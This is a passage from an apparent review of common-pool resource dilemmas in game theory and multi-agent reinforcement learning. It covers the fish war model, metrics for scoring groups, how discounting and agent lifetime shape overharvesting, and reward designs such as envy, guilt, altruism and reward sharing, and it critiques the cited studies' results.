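Suppose each of the five fishers takes ten tons a month as long as everyone else has done so, but after any violation takes as much as possible in every later month. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. A fisher who breaks the agreement can catch at most the 60 tons the other four leave, which empties the lake. If he complies, he catches more than that within seven months. The threat is credible because sparing fish gains nothing once everyone else is going to empty the lake. But it no longer deters overfishing when everyone knows which month is the last.

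The classic model of such a conflict is the fish war of Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*. Two users share a stock that changes by the rule

next stock = (stock − both catches)^α

where α is at most 1. If α is below 1, an unfished stock settles at 1. Each user values a catch by its logarithm, so that an extra ton matters less the more one already has, and discounts the future by δ. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, worked out what happens under three assumptions about what the users respond to.

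If the two users act as one owner, they take a share 1 − αδ of the stock between them each period. If each responds only to the current stock, as in Levhari and Mirman's model, each takes

(1 − αδ) / (2 − αδ)

With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the joint owners take 55% of the stock and the rivals take 71%. The stock settles at 0.45 under the owners and 0.29 under the rivals, so the rivals end up catching 17% less per period despite taking a larger share.

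The rivals would do as well as joint owners if each had to commit at the start to a fixed schedule of catches. As with the fishers with fixed quotas in the lake, this is because a user who spares fish knows that the rival won't catch more as a result. Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could require users to announce their catches years ahead and hold them to those amounts. But the result depends on the resource growing predictably and on users not affecting each other's prices.

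In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) let the users remember past catches and threaten to return permanently to the fish war after a violation. With α = 0.5, Amir and Nannerup's equations imply that this threat can support the joint owners' catch if δ is at least about 0.55. (This value corrects a sign error in their final formula.) Cave also found that repeated or severe defections limit how much cooperation such threats can achieve.

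Learning agents can also become restrained because others respond to them. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained a selfish agent alongside four imitators, which earned an extra reward for matching its level of restraint. This improved the group's results in both Harvest and Cleanup. When the researchers continued the training without imitators, the selfish learners went back to free-riding.

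Restraint among selfish agents therefore doesn't show that a simulation lacks a dilemma or that the agents care about each other. A researcher can test why an agent holds back by replacing its companions with scripted ones that ignore what it does. If the agent then starts to overuse the resource, it was probably holding back because of how the others would respond.

### Scoring a group

In a single-agent game, the total reward is usually score enough. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can describe a group whose members' interests partly conflict, and they use four. For N agents that play T steps and earn total rewards R₁ to R_N, the measures for one episode are:

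- Efficiency = (R₁ + … + R_N) / T
- Equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × total reward)
- Sustainability = the average step at which an agent collects a reward, averaged over agents
- Peace = (NT − steps that agents spend in time-out) / T

The fraction subtracted in the equality formula is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 1/N if one agent earns everything.

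Piatti and colleagues adapted this set of measures for GovSim. They define efficiency as the total catch divided by the 600 tons that a full lake can sustainably supply in a year, capped at 100%. Survival time is the number of months the stock stays above the collapse level, and the survival rate is the proportion of runs that last all twelve months. Over-usage is the percentage of individual catches that exceed the sustainability threshold.

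The next table shows scores for three invented groups of five fishers, each starting with a full lake. In the cautious group, everyone takes four tons a month. In the full-yield group, everyone takes ten. The lopsided group takes 50, 50, 40 and 100 tons in total in the first four months, with one fisher getting 60% of every catch and the others splitting the rest equally. Over-usage means that a fisher catches more than a fifth of the group's threshold.

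| | Cautious | Lopsided | Full-yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total catch (tons) | 240 | 240 | 600 |
| Efficiency | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Equality | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sustainability (mean month) | 6.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Survival time (months) | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Over-usage | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The cautious and lopsided groups have the same efficiency, although the cautious group leaves a full lake and the lopsided group an empty one. The cautious group scores as well as the full-yield group on every measure except catch and efficiency, although it wastes 360 tons. If survival time were the only measure, a group that never fished would get full marks. *Theory of Scene* therefore reports both how long the resource lasts and how much the agents get out of it.

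Efficiency also depends on what counts as the best possible total. A GovSim group that takes 50 tons a month and then empties the lake in month twelve scores 100%, the same as a group that leaves it full. Willis and colleagues rescale the total reward so that the worst possible play scores 0 and the best scores 1. Their best play includes taking the whole stock in the last round, so a group that holds back in all 20 rounds scores only about 0.95.

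High equality can mean that everyone did equally badly when the resource collapsed. In GovSim, groups of Claude 3 Haiku scored 91% on equality although none of their lakes survived past the first month. GPT-4o scored 94% with an average survival time of 9.3 months.

A higher sustainability score is not always better, because the score depends on when agents collect rewards but not on how much they collect. A group that fishes steadily for twelve months scores 6.5, but one that waits until December and then empties the lake scores 12.

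Peace is the average number of agents in play. If five agents play 1,000 steps and take 40 hits in total, each removing an agent for 25 steps, peace is 4 out of 5. But agents that have learned to avoid a guarded patch don't get hit, so a group can score 5 even if one member controls the best trees by threat alone.

The formula for over-usage in Piatti and colleagues' paper compares each agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group, which is 50 tons when the lake is full. Five fishers could therefore take 20 tons each and empty the lake with an over-usage of zero. The reported figures can't come from that formula if it is applied to actual catches. Groups of Llama-3-70B agents emptied the lake in the first month with an over-usage of 38.7%, but at most one of the five fishers can catch more than 50 of the 100 tons, so the maximum would be 20%. The researchers presumably used each agent's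 share of the threshold, or counted what the agents asked for instead of what they got.

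## How lifetime and time horizon change what agents learn

Extending the five-fisher lake game from six months to twelve was enough to make greed a bad response to four moderate fishers. Simulations can also limit an agent's time in other ways, and "lifetime" can refer to any of them. An agent may starve after a limited number of steps. It may have one episode or thousands to learn from. Its discount factor limits how far ahead it has reason to plan. It may also know which round is the last.

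A long-lived agent may still give little weight to distant rewards or have few lives in which to learn. The agents in the commons game never die, but with a discount factor of 0.99 they give a reward 500 steps away less than 1% of its full weight. Payne and colleagues' foragers could live for up to 3,000 steps, but they had to learn within a single life.

### When waiting pays for a sole owner

Suppose that one agent owns the whole resource, that its reward is proportional to its harvest, and that it doesn't need to eat to survive. If each unit it leaves grows by a factor g per step, a unit spared for t steps becomes gᵗ units, and the agent values each of them at γᵗ. Waiting pays only if (γg)ᵗ is greater than 1, which means

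γ × g > 1

| Resource | Growth factor of a spared unit | Waiting pays if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging pasture | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| Logistic stock with r = 0.4, nearly empty | 1.4 | 0.714 |
| GovSim's lake, with less than 50 tons left | 2 | 0.5 |

An agent gains by leaving some of the stock to grow only if the stock doubles before a future reward loses half its value. The foraging pasture takes 139 steps to double, but at γ = 0.99 a reward loses half its value in 69 steps. An agent that planned perfectly with that discount factor would strip the pasture as fast as it could, even if it were alone. The same agent would leave 50 tons of fish in a full lake, because they double in a single step.

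The need to eat gives an agent another reason to wait, but it has little effect on what an impatient agent learns. A greedy agent alone in the pasture starves at about step 397, and at γ = 0.99 a reward that far away has less than 2% of its full weight.

If growth is logistic, a spared unit adds less as the stock gets larger. The owner then leaves the stock x at which one more spared unit would only just pay:

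γ × (1 + r(1 − 2x/K)) = 1

With r = 0.4 and K = 100, the owner leaves 48.7 units when γ is 0.99, 36.1 when it is 0.9, 18.8 when it is 0.8, and nothing when it is 0.714 or below. Slight impatience reduces the steady harvest only a little, from a maximum of 10 units per step to 9.2 at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.8 the harvest drops to 6.1.

The mathematician Colin Clark made this point about real animals in 1973, arguing that even a sole owner could maximize profit by hunting blue whales to extinction, because whales breed slowly and the money from selling them could earn more elsewhere. The argument is weaker if the price of whales is expected to rise, because whales left alive would then become more valuable as well as reproduce. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979) dropped the assumption that benefits are proportional to the harvest.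 They found that extinction can still be optimal when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, but only if the initial stock is small.

Sharing makes the condition harder to meet. If N users will split the spared unit equally, the user who spared it gains only when (γg)ᵗ exceeds N. With ten users of the foraging pasture, this takes 462 steps without discounting, about 580 if γ is 0.999, and about 2,350 if γ is 0.996.

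Patience can still change a group's incentives if overuse risks environmental collapse, as Wolfram Barfuss and colleagues showed with a model in 2020. If the collapse is severe enough and far enough away, cooperation can become the best choice for actors who care sufficiently about the future, whatever the others do. Under other conditions, the dilemma remains no matter how much the actors care about the future.

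### One life to learn in

Payne and colleagues tested two kinds of learner in the pasture, one using the neuro-evolution method with 30 competing networks and the other using Q-learning. Both updated their networks at every step. The networks' inputs were the size of the stock, the number of agents alive, the number gathering, and how many agents had chosen each option in the previous step.

In the first experiments, an agent chose between greedy and moderate foraging. In later ones, it chose among three moderate energy thresholds and a greedy one. The researchers also gave some agents a memory, a network layer that processes the last 25 observations in order and can in principle pick up a trend. They ran each experiment 30 times.

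| Agents | Options | Memory | Steps | Neuro-evolution | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | 1,000 | Turns greedy and starves | 16% survive |
| 10 | 2 | No | 1,000 | All die | All die |
| 1 | 4 | No | 1,000 | Most die | Most die |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | 1,000 | Most survive | Most survive |
| 10 | 4 | No | 3,000 | All die | All die |
| 10 | 4 | Yes | 3,000 | Survive in 14% of runs | Most die |

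Agents trained with neuro-evolution learned to be greedy faster and more reliably than those trained with Q-learning, and this was a disadvantage in this pasture. Agents often switched to moderate options after the stock ran out, but by then nothing could regrow. The researchers describe the surviving agents without memory as lucky because those agents had failed to learn the strategy that maximized their reward.

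(Fourteen percent is an odd share of 30 runs, since four runs would be 13% and five would be 17%. It may be the share of the 300 agents that survived.)

The researchers conclude that memory lets a lone agent balance present against future rewards, but that a group of such agents still suffers the tragedy of the commons. The claim about lone agents is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out a more mundane explanation.

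An agent that learns nothing and picks between two options at random at every step gathers half the time, taking an average of 2.5 units per step. A stock of 500 units regrows exactly that much, so whether the pasture lasts depends on small chance differences. With four options, the same agent chooses greed only a quarter of the time. Its energy settles near 80, the highest of the moderate thresholds, and it takes about 2 units per step. If nothing caps the growth of the stock, the pasture doubles by about step 325, and after that even constant gathering does not shrink it.

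In the four-option experiments, an agent can survive just by being slow to learn. Payne and colleagues report that lone agents with memory made a more mixed set of choices, which is also how a slow learner would behave. But there is some evidence against this explanation, because the neuro-evolution agent with memory favored greed at first and cut back when the stock began to fall quickly, which a random chooser wouldn't do. Feeding the memory layer the same 25 observations in scrambled order would be a good test. If just as many agents survived, they couldn't have been relying on the trend.

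Survival for 1,000 steps is also a weak sign that a lone agent has managed its pasture well. If it forages moderately for 200 steps and greedily after that, it empties the pasture at about step 520. By then it has stored more than 1,000 units of energy, enough to live until about step 1,027. It would count as a survivor, although its pasture was bare for almost half of the run.

### Short-sightedness or a social dilemma?

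Lone agents without memory exhausted their pasture, so short-sightedness would be enough to explain why ten of the same agents exhaust a shared one.

These agents also had little chance to learn better behavior. A greedy agent's energy keeps rising for about 30 steps after the point of no return, so its rewards worsen only when it is too late to change the outcome.

An agent that estimates future rewards might do better, but only if it gives them enough weight. The paper doesn't report the Q-learners' discount factor. The reward is the logarithm of the agent's energy, so at γ = 0.99 a greedy life earns a total discounted reward of about 540, compared with only about 400 for a moderate life that never ends. If Payne and colleagues used that common value, the Q-learners that emptied their pastures had learned the better of these two strategies for their objective.

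The comparison between agents with memory is more informative. Most survived alone and most died in groups of ten, as one would expect if sharing the stock caused the deaths. But the group had to last three times as long, and each agent had to learn while nine others were changing their behavior. Each agent's choice also had a tenth of the effect on the shared stock, so its consequences were harder to detect.

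The researchers could separate these explanations by giving each of ten agents its own fenced pasture with 500 units and running them for 3,000 steps. The agents would still receive reports about one another, but none could take what another spared. If they survived with fences and died without them, sharing would be the cause. A second test could put one learner among nine agents that always forage moderately. By the earlier arithmetic, the pasture can support two greedy agents out of ten, so the learner could become greedy without killing anyone. This would show whether it exploits restrained companions even when it can conserve.

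### Learning by dying

In a 2023 study, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis trained agents in the same environment using episodic neuro-evolution, which scores each network by its reward over a whole episode. Payne and colleagues report that a lone agent starved in a few early episodes but foraged moderately from then on. Groups trained by the same method still exhausted the pasture.

This is better evidence of a social dilemma than the single-life experiments provide, because the same kind of learner could conserve when alone. The lone agent learned to conserve because repeated deaths let it compare its total reward from foraging heavily over a short life with its total from foraging moderately over a long one.

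The episode must be long enough for a moderate agent to collect more total reward than a greedy one. With the logarithmic reward, a greedy lone agent collects about 2,140 points before it starves at step 397. A moderate agent needs until about step 545 to collect as many, and has about 3,920 after 1,000 steps. If the episodes stopped at step 500, the greedy agent would have the higher total, and with more practice an agent would only learn to be greedier.

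Selfish agents can also learn restraint in pairs. Ritz, Ratke and colleagues, in *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated predators to hunt prey that reproduce only when no predator is near. The predators learned over 7,000 episodes of 3,000 steps each, with a reward for each catch and none for sparing prey. In a demonstration with two predators and at most six prey, the predators at first hunted too poorly to threaten the herd. As they improved, they killed all the prey. With further practice, they learned to leave about two alive at the end of an episode.

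At first the agents always moved at full speed, but with more training they alternated between moving fast and waiting. This change matters because the researchers counted an episode as successful herding if one to ten prey were alive at the end, and clumsy hunters could also meet that criterion.

In the experiments with a lone predator, the predator learned to maintain a sizable herd, even though its discount factor of 0.99 seems too low for such patience. Prey needed at least 100 steps between births, so a herd couldn't double before future catches lost half their value. The condition for a sole owner assumes that a unit is available the moment the owner wants it, but a predator has to chase its prey. A larger herd probably makes the next catch quicker, which gives the predator another reason to let the herd grow.

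Ritz and colleagues suggest that each of the two predators learned to avoid the loss of the last prey, whichever of them caught it. That would explain why both had an incentive to keep the herd alive, but not why neither left the waiting to the other. Two predators are also a much easier case than ten foragers. The researchers tried three predators as well, but mainly to study group hunting.

### When hunger leaves no time to wait

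In the same simulation, the researchers varied how long a predator could survive without a first catch, from 200 to 2,000 steps. Each catch extended its life by a fixed amount. Predators did not herd when there were only two prey at the start and little time before starvation. They herded the most when prey were few and survival time was long.

A hungry predator has good reason to eat the last prey, even if it values future rewards highly, because it would otherwise die before the herd recovers. Raising the discount factor wouldn't lead it to spare the prey, since it wouldn't live long enough to collect the later rewards.

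A short life can also prevent an agent from learning basic skills. The researchers made some predators slow, so that they had to work together to catch anything. An episode failed if the predators either caught nothing or left no herd. With the slowest predators and the smallest zone for sharing a catch, 96% of episodes failed when the initial survival time was 500 steps, but only 6% failed when it was 1,500. Few of the slow predators with short lives ever caught any prey, so an experimenter could easily blame greed for failures that came from a lack of hunting practice.

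Agents in the foraging problem face no such emergency, since they overuse the pasture while they are well fed. A simulation built to study poverty would need different parameters, so that agents must harvest to avoid going hungry even though they know it will deplete the stock.

### Populations that never start over

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* describes a population that evolves without rewards or resets. The simulation begins with 330 agents on a grid of 80,000 cells and runs for a million steps. An agent's network doesn't change during its life. An agent that keeps its energy up for 140 steps produces a child beside it that has a slightly altered copy of the parent's network. An agent dies after 200 steps without energy, or once it is older than 650 steps.

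These agents have no discount factor, but natural selection creates something like one. Even in the best climate on the map, an empty cell next to food takes almost 500 steps on average to refill. A patch with many such cells produces food more often, but much of what an agent spares will still feed whoever lives there after it. Those are likely to be its children, since they appear beside their parents. The researchers raise selection through relatives as a possible explanation and leave it for later work.

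At the start, food was plentiful and most agents traveled long distances. After about 200,000 steps, food had grown scarcer, and a second type of agent spread, which stayed near a patch and waited for it to regrow. The two types then coexisted. When the researchers tested individual agents in small separate worlds, the agents ate more at first in response to new agents appearing, though the group later slowed down again.

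Overeating did less lasting damage in the agents' world than in the foraging pasture. A little food also appeared at random, far from any other food, so the resource could come back after agents had eaten everything. On an empty map, this would produce about four items per step. One item feeds an agent for 40 steps, so this food could in principle support about 160 agents if they found all of it.

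Even so, three of the five runs collapsed after several generations, and the detailed results come from one of the two that lasted. Worlds without resets can collapse, and studying only a survivor leaves out the foragers in the worlds that failed. To learn whether restraint prevents collapse, a researcher would have to count restrained foragers in all five worlds before any of them failed, and preferably in many more than five.

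### When everyone knows the end

Emptying the lake in month twelve looks like overuse, but it wastes nothing if the world really ends there.

If agents can gather only a limited amount per step, the final harvest can begin well before the end of the run. A lone forager with a stock of 400 units can gather 2 units per step forever. If it can gather up to 5 units per step and knows when the run will stop, it can start gathering at that full rate 102 steps before the end without running out early. A perfectly informed forager would therefore appear greedy for the last tenth of a 1,000-step run. A sole owner of GovSim's lake could wait until the last month, because one month is enough to catch everything.

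When several users know which round is last, cooperation can also break down in earlier rounds. In month twelve, the last month, each of five selfish fishers takes as much as possible. In month eleven, a fisher who takes an extra ton loses 0.4 tons in month twelve, and the others can't punish him because they were going to empty the lake anyway. So all five overfish in month eleven. The same reasoning applies to month ten, and so on back to the first month. This argument holds only if every fisher is selfish, reasons that far ahead, and expects the others to do the same.

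To overuse a resource because the run is about to end, an agent must know the time. The agents in the commons game see the squares around them but no clock. Payne and colleagues' networks don't receive the step number either, and their memory of 25 observations is far too short for them to count to 1,000. Overuse near the end of such a run needs another explanation, such as a stock that was already shrinking.

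Ending a run at random avoids last-round effects, but it may also remove the reason for restraint. If a run has a 1% chance of stopping after each step, the next step happens with probability 0.99, the one after that with probability 0.99², and so on. For an agent that maximizes its expected total reward, this is the same as a discount factor of 0.99. Such a run lasts about 100 steps on average, which is too short for a linear-reward owner to gain from waiting in the foraging pasture.

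### Does one-shot learning resemble policy?

Payne and colleagues justify giving agents a single lifetime by comparing it to climate change and resource management. Planning theorists call such problems "wicked", partly because every attempted solution has lasting consequences and nobody can go back and try another. Payne and colleagues' objection to episodic training is fair if the trained agents are supposed to represent a community with only one fishery.

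But an agent that learns within one life can still get more than one chance. In *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) placed a lone forager on a track of seven squares with two food patches, three squares apart. Only one patch offered food at a time, and they switched every ten steps. The food in the active patch also dwindled, so the best plan was to leave early, go without food during the walk, and reach the other patch just as its food appeared. The researchers never reset the forager's position or the clock.

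A standard learning program didn't find this plan. A version that weighed the later consequences of its choices did much better but left each patch a few steps too soon. When the researchers also gave that version a representation of the time, its moves matched the best plan.

The forager had one life but faced the same problem every 20 steps. If it left at the wrong time, it lost one meal and could learn from the mistake. In the foraging pasture, the fatal mistake happens once, and the agent can detect it from its rewards only afterwards. Bai and colleagues' success therefore gives little reason to expect that the same method would save a pasture.

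Payne and colleagues' agents also start with less information than a government or a village. Their networks begin with random weights, which contain no information about whether a stock can run out. Managers can estimate growth rates before they set a quota, and fishers know of other fisheries that collapsed, which teaches them some of what a learning agent learns from earlier episodes. The researchers also had more than one attempt, since they tuned the settings of the evolutionary method to increase the agents' reward.

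These agents' failure is good evidence against managing a slow-growing resource by trial and error on short-term rewards, but much weaker evidence about irreversible decisions in general, because the agents could not consider a collapse before it happened.

To model policy more closely, a simulation could train agents on thousands of pastures with different growth rates and starting stocks, then give them a single attempt at a new pasture whose growth rate they don't know. They would have general knowledge of how resources fail but would still have to judge the new pasture before it became too depleted to recover. Fisheries scientists do something similar when they test a harvest rule on many simulated fish populations before anyone applies it at sea.

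## How the reward changes behaviour

A selfish agent maximizes its own reward, but the simulation's designer decides what earns a reward. In the commons game, agents earn a reward for each apple they eat. In the foraging pasture, the reward is the logarithm of an agent's stored energy, although Payne and colleagues count agents as successful only if they live sustainably. Whether selfish agents deplete a resource therefore depends partly on what the designer rewards.

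### One pasture, four rewards

Suppose a forager has the pasture to itself, with a stock of 500 units, 100 units of energy and a discount factor of 0.99. A greedy forager gathers at every step, while a moderate one gathers only when its energy falls to a threshold, set at either 200 or 50. The greedy forager starves at about step 397, as before, but the moderate forager never runs out of food at either threshold.

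The table lists each forager's total discounted reward under four rules. The first rewards each unit gathered, the second gives the logarithm of stored energy at each step, and the third gives one point for each step the forager is alive. The fourth gives one point for each step the forager's energy is between 40 and 110.

| Behaviour | Units gathered | Logarithm of energy | Steps alive | Energy within limits |
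|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 376 | 540 | 98 | 5 |
| Moderate, threshold 200 | 286 | 520 | 100 | 4 |
| Moderate, threshold 50 | 156 | 400 | 100 | 100 |

Greedy foraging is the best choice under the first two rewards and the worst under the third. Foraging with a threshold of 50 is the worst choice under the first two and the best under the fourth. (The greedy forager beats the hoarder in the last column only because its energy passes through the limits again on the way to starvation.)

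The reward for staying alive favours restraint, but by less than 2%, a difference that a learning agent could easily miss.

The greedy forager scores highest in the first two columns because future rewards are discounted. Without discounting, the forager with a threshold of 200 gathers about 2,100 units over 1,000 steps, compared with 1,950 for the more frugal forager and 695 for the greedy one. The forager with a threshold of 200 also earns the most under the logarithmic reward. Even a patient forager gains by hoarding under this reward, because a logarithm keeps rising, though ever more slowly. Doubling a store from 100 to 200 units adds as much reward as doubling it from 200 to 400.

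In Levhari and Mirman's fish war, each user's reward is the logarithm of its catch. A user who took all the fish would catch nothing afterwards, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no user ever does this. A forager with a full store doesn't have this reason to hold back.

### Needs that can be met

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) presents small grid worlds built around rewards with an upper limit. In one, an agent loses points if it is too hungry or too full. In another, food regrows more slowly when little is left, and not at all once it is gone. The researchers tested these worlds only with an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules. It is not yet known whether learning agents with limited needs would conserve the food.

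A third simulated world adds gold, which the agent can collect without limit. This is closer to the position of commercial fishers, who can sell the fish they don't eat, so a limited appetite need not limit their catch or protect the fishery.

Agents with limited needs can still have conflicting interests. By the earlier arithmetic, sixteen agents can all survive in the ten-agent pasture of 5,000 units, but only if they fast for about 50 steps, until their energy is almost gone. With the limits used above, each agent starts losing points after 30 steps. From then on, an agent does better by eating while the others keep fasting.

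### Guilt and envy

All four rewards ignore what other agents get. Hughes and colleagues changed this by adapting a model from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike both falling behind others and getting ahead of them. If N agents earn rewards r₁ to r_N, agent i maximizes

rᵢ − a × [sum of max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0)] / (N − 1) − b × [sum of max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)] / (N − 1)

where both sums run over the other agents. The first penalty acts like envy and the second like guilt. Agents in Harvest seldom eat at the same moment, so the program compares running totals in which older apples count for less.

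The researchers got their strongest results with a = 5 and b = 0.05. Suppose one fisher in the five-fisher lake catches 20 tons while the others catch ten each. Guilt lowers the greedy fisher's reward by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 tons. That won't stop him, because each extra ton reduces his catch the next month by only 0.4 tons. The guilt weight would have to exceed 0.6 for overfishing to leave him worse off. Envy lowers each of the others' rewards by 5 × 10/4 = 12.5 tons, which is more than their whole catch, so they would give up a lot to reduce his. In this version of Harvest, agents could do that with a beam that took one point from the user and 50 from the target.

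In groups of five, guilt improved the harvest only slightly, even when all the agents had it. Envy helped much more, and a single envious agent was enough, but the groups lost a huge amount of reward to fines.

The envy penalty stopped helping when it was delayed, which suggests that it worked partly as an early warning. An agent loses reward from an empty patch long after the overharvesting, but the envy penalty comes immediately, while the agent can still fine the one responsible. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from making the problem easier to learn.

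### Altruists and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues gave each agent a preferred way of dividing rewards between itself and others, which psychologists call its social value orientation. They expressed it as an angle:

angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to how far the actual angle is from that target. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, which played HarvestPatch in randomly drawn groups of five.

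| Population | Total reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 |
| All at 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 |

The altruists earned by far the most in total, but a few of them earned most of that total. An altruist can reach its target only if another agent eats, so a minority specialized in eating. Having fewer active harvesters also put less pressure on the patches, which may explain much of the gain.

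The experiment by McKee's group shows that the typical member of a purely altruistic population earns little, but it provides much weaker evidence that diversity itself is useful. The group concluded that diversity helps, because the median reward was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. However, the uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°, while the mixed ones had averages from 15° to 75°. The only average in both sets is 45°, where the mixed populations earned 15% more in total, a difference of 98 points, but their totals had a standard deviation of 236.

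### How much an agent can keep

How much must agents care about each other before they stop overharvesting? *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* answers this by having agents exchange a fixed share of their rewards. If an agent keeps a share s, then

new reward = s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the others

An agent is selfish at s = 1 and values everyone's reward equally at s = 1/N. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate.

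In the lake, a fisher who takes an extra ton keeps s tons of it. If he spares it, each of the five fishers catches 0.4 tons more the next month, and because they all gain equally, he still has 0.4 tons after the exchange. He therefore spares the ton only if s is below 0.4. In general, if a spared unit grows to g units that N users share equally, the limit on s is g/N, which falls as the number of users rises for a given g.

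For Commons Harvest, the researchers had to estimate the level by training agents. They began with a single agent and added others one at a time, so that the agents learned how apples regrow before competing for them. Groups of two to four sustained the orchard, but groups of five to seven stripped it. The researchers then lowered s in stages for the selfish groups of seven, training them for 9,000 episodes at each stage. They repeated the whole procedure five times.

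| Share kept (s) | Average group reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | 231 |
| 0.33 | 295 | 171 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 48 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 30 |

The self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the group's reward is still not statistically worse than the best measured. It was estimated to be between 0.29 and 0.33. At 0.29, an agent values its own apple about two and a half times as much as any one other agent's apple.

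The agents at 0.29 had also trained for longer than those at 0.33, which may account for some of the jump. In a separate test, the researchers started with agents that had only foraged alone. These groups learned to cooperate even when agents kept a share slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. They did not learn to cooperate when agents kept everything. The estimate is best read as the share at which a group that already overharvests can learn to stop. A group that has never overharvested may be able to cooperate while its agents keep more.

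Sharing rewards didn't make the agents good at working together. Even with fully shared rewards, all seven agents would have earned more if one had harvested alone while the other six stayed in an empty corner.

The method can also show that a game is not a dilemma. In a game about gathering mushrooms, exchanging rewards did not help, because selfish agents already did best by eating the kind that also rewarded the others. Each mushroom eaten made more of the same kind appear, so the other agents then ate more of that kind too.

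### Adding fairness to altruism

Since altruism can concentrate the harvest among a few agents, several researchers have combined it with a preference for equal outcomes. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in Harvest. Pairs with both preferences collected 0.72 apples per step between them, compared with 0.58 for pairs that maximized their average reward, 0.49 for selfish pairs and 0.43 for pairs with envy and guilt. These results come from a single random seed, so chance may explain some of the differences.

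Fairness explained little of the change in behaviour. When Wei and colleagues varied the strength of the fairness preference in groups of five, only an extreme setting improved the harvest, and even that didn't fully prevent the decline. Selfish pairs already scored 0.99 on equality, so a preference for equality would have given them little reason to stop.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) replaced each agent's long-run reward with its logarithm. Each agent maximizes the logarithm of its own reward plus k times the sum of the others' logarithms. An extra apple then counts ten times as much if it goes to an agent with two apples as if it goes to one with 20.

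The researchers tested this with seven agents in the river-cleaning game Cleanup. With k = 1, the group collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training. Groups that maximized the plain sum of rewards collected about 40, and only two of the seven agents learned to harvest. Of the values of k tested, 0.7 gave the largest harvest and 1 the smallest. Some self-interest helped, perhaps because it gave each agent a clearer signal about its own actions. But Cleanup tests whether agents will work for the group, and the researchers note that seven agents don't harvest enough to make apples scarce.

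The same team then turned to Harvest. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), all agents maximize one shared objective, the sum of

V^(1−α) / (1 − α)

over the agents, where V is an agent's long-run reward plus a small constant. At α = 1, the formula becomes log V. At α = 0, only the total matters, and as α grows, the objective depends more and more on the worst-off agent. Suppose that two agents can earn either 10 each or 25 and 1. The plain sum favours the unequal split, 26 to 20, while the logarithms favour the equal one, 4.6 to 3.2.

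The researchers compared fair versions of two training methods, with α set to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with the same methods applied to the plain sum. The fair versions collected slightly more apples and usually divided them more equally, although one did worse on equality at 1.5. An earlier fair method from the same team did about as well as the better of the new ones. Small gaps between the methods mean little, because the plotted ranges show fluctuations during training rather than differences between repeated runs. All the methods, even with the plain sum, learned to keep apples growing until the end of the 500-step episodes, so the experiment provides more evidence about how agents divide a harvest than about how they avoid destroying it.

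### Learning the reward from good outcomes

In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) used a program to work out what to reward. They recorded 500 episodes in which two agents moved at random around a tree with 16 apples, and removed some of the apples halfway through each episode. They ranked the episodes by how well the pair coped, judging by apples eaten, apples left, inequality and the time between meals. The program then fitted a reward function that gave higher totals to the higher-ranked episodes.

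The chosen version of the reward combines one point per apple with a learned reward based on six features, such as the number of apples left and how densely apples grow around each agent. It strongly rewards agents for being near plenty of apples, so it partly rewards them for maintaining the supply.

The researchers then ran 500 test episodes in which they removed apples again, but also slowed regrowth for a while and made one agent temporarily move at random. Agents trained with the learned reward ate the last apple in 13.2% of these episodes, well below the rates for random agents, for agents trained with PPO (a standard learning method) on apples alone, and for agents trained with QMIX, which combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team. They also ate more apples than any of the others. However, they did not differ significantly from the QMIX agents on the researchers' own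 resilience score. In a larger world with four agents and three trees, the learned-reward agents ate the last apple in six of 50 episodes, compared with 25 for the PPO agents, and ate about 37% more apples.

The researchers tried 27 versions of the learned reward. Some produced agents so cautious that they preserved the apples but barely ate. The researchers chose the final version by looking for both a high harvest and few last apples eaten, so its good results on these measures are less surprising than they would be for a reward chosen in advance.

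The QMIX agents at first drifted to parts of the grid without apples, so the researchers raised their reward from one point per apple to ten. Multiplying every reward by ten can change what an agent learns without changing which behaviour is best, so a group's failure under one reward doesn't always mean that the reward favoured overuse.

### Solving a dilemma or removing it

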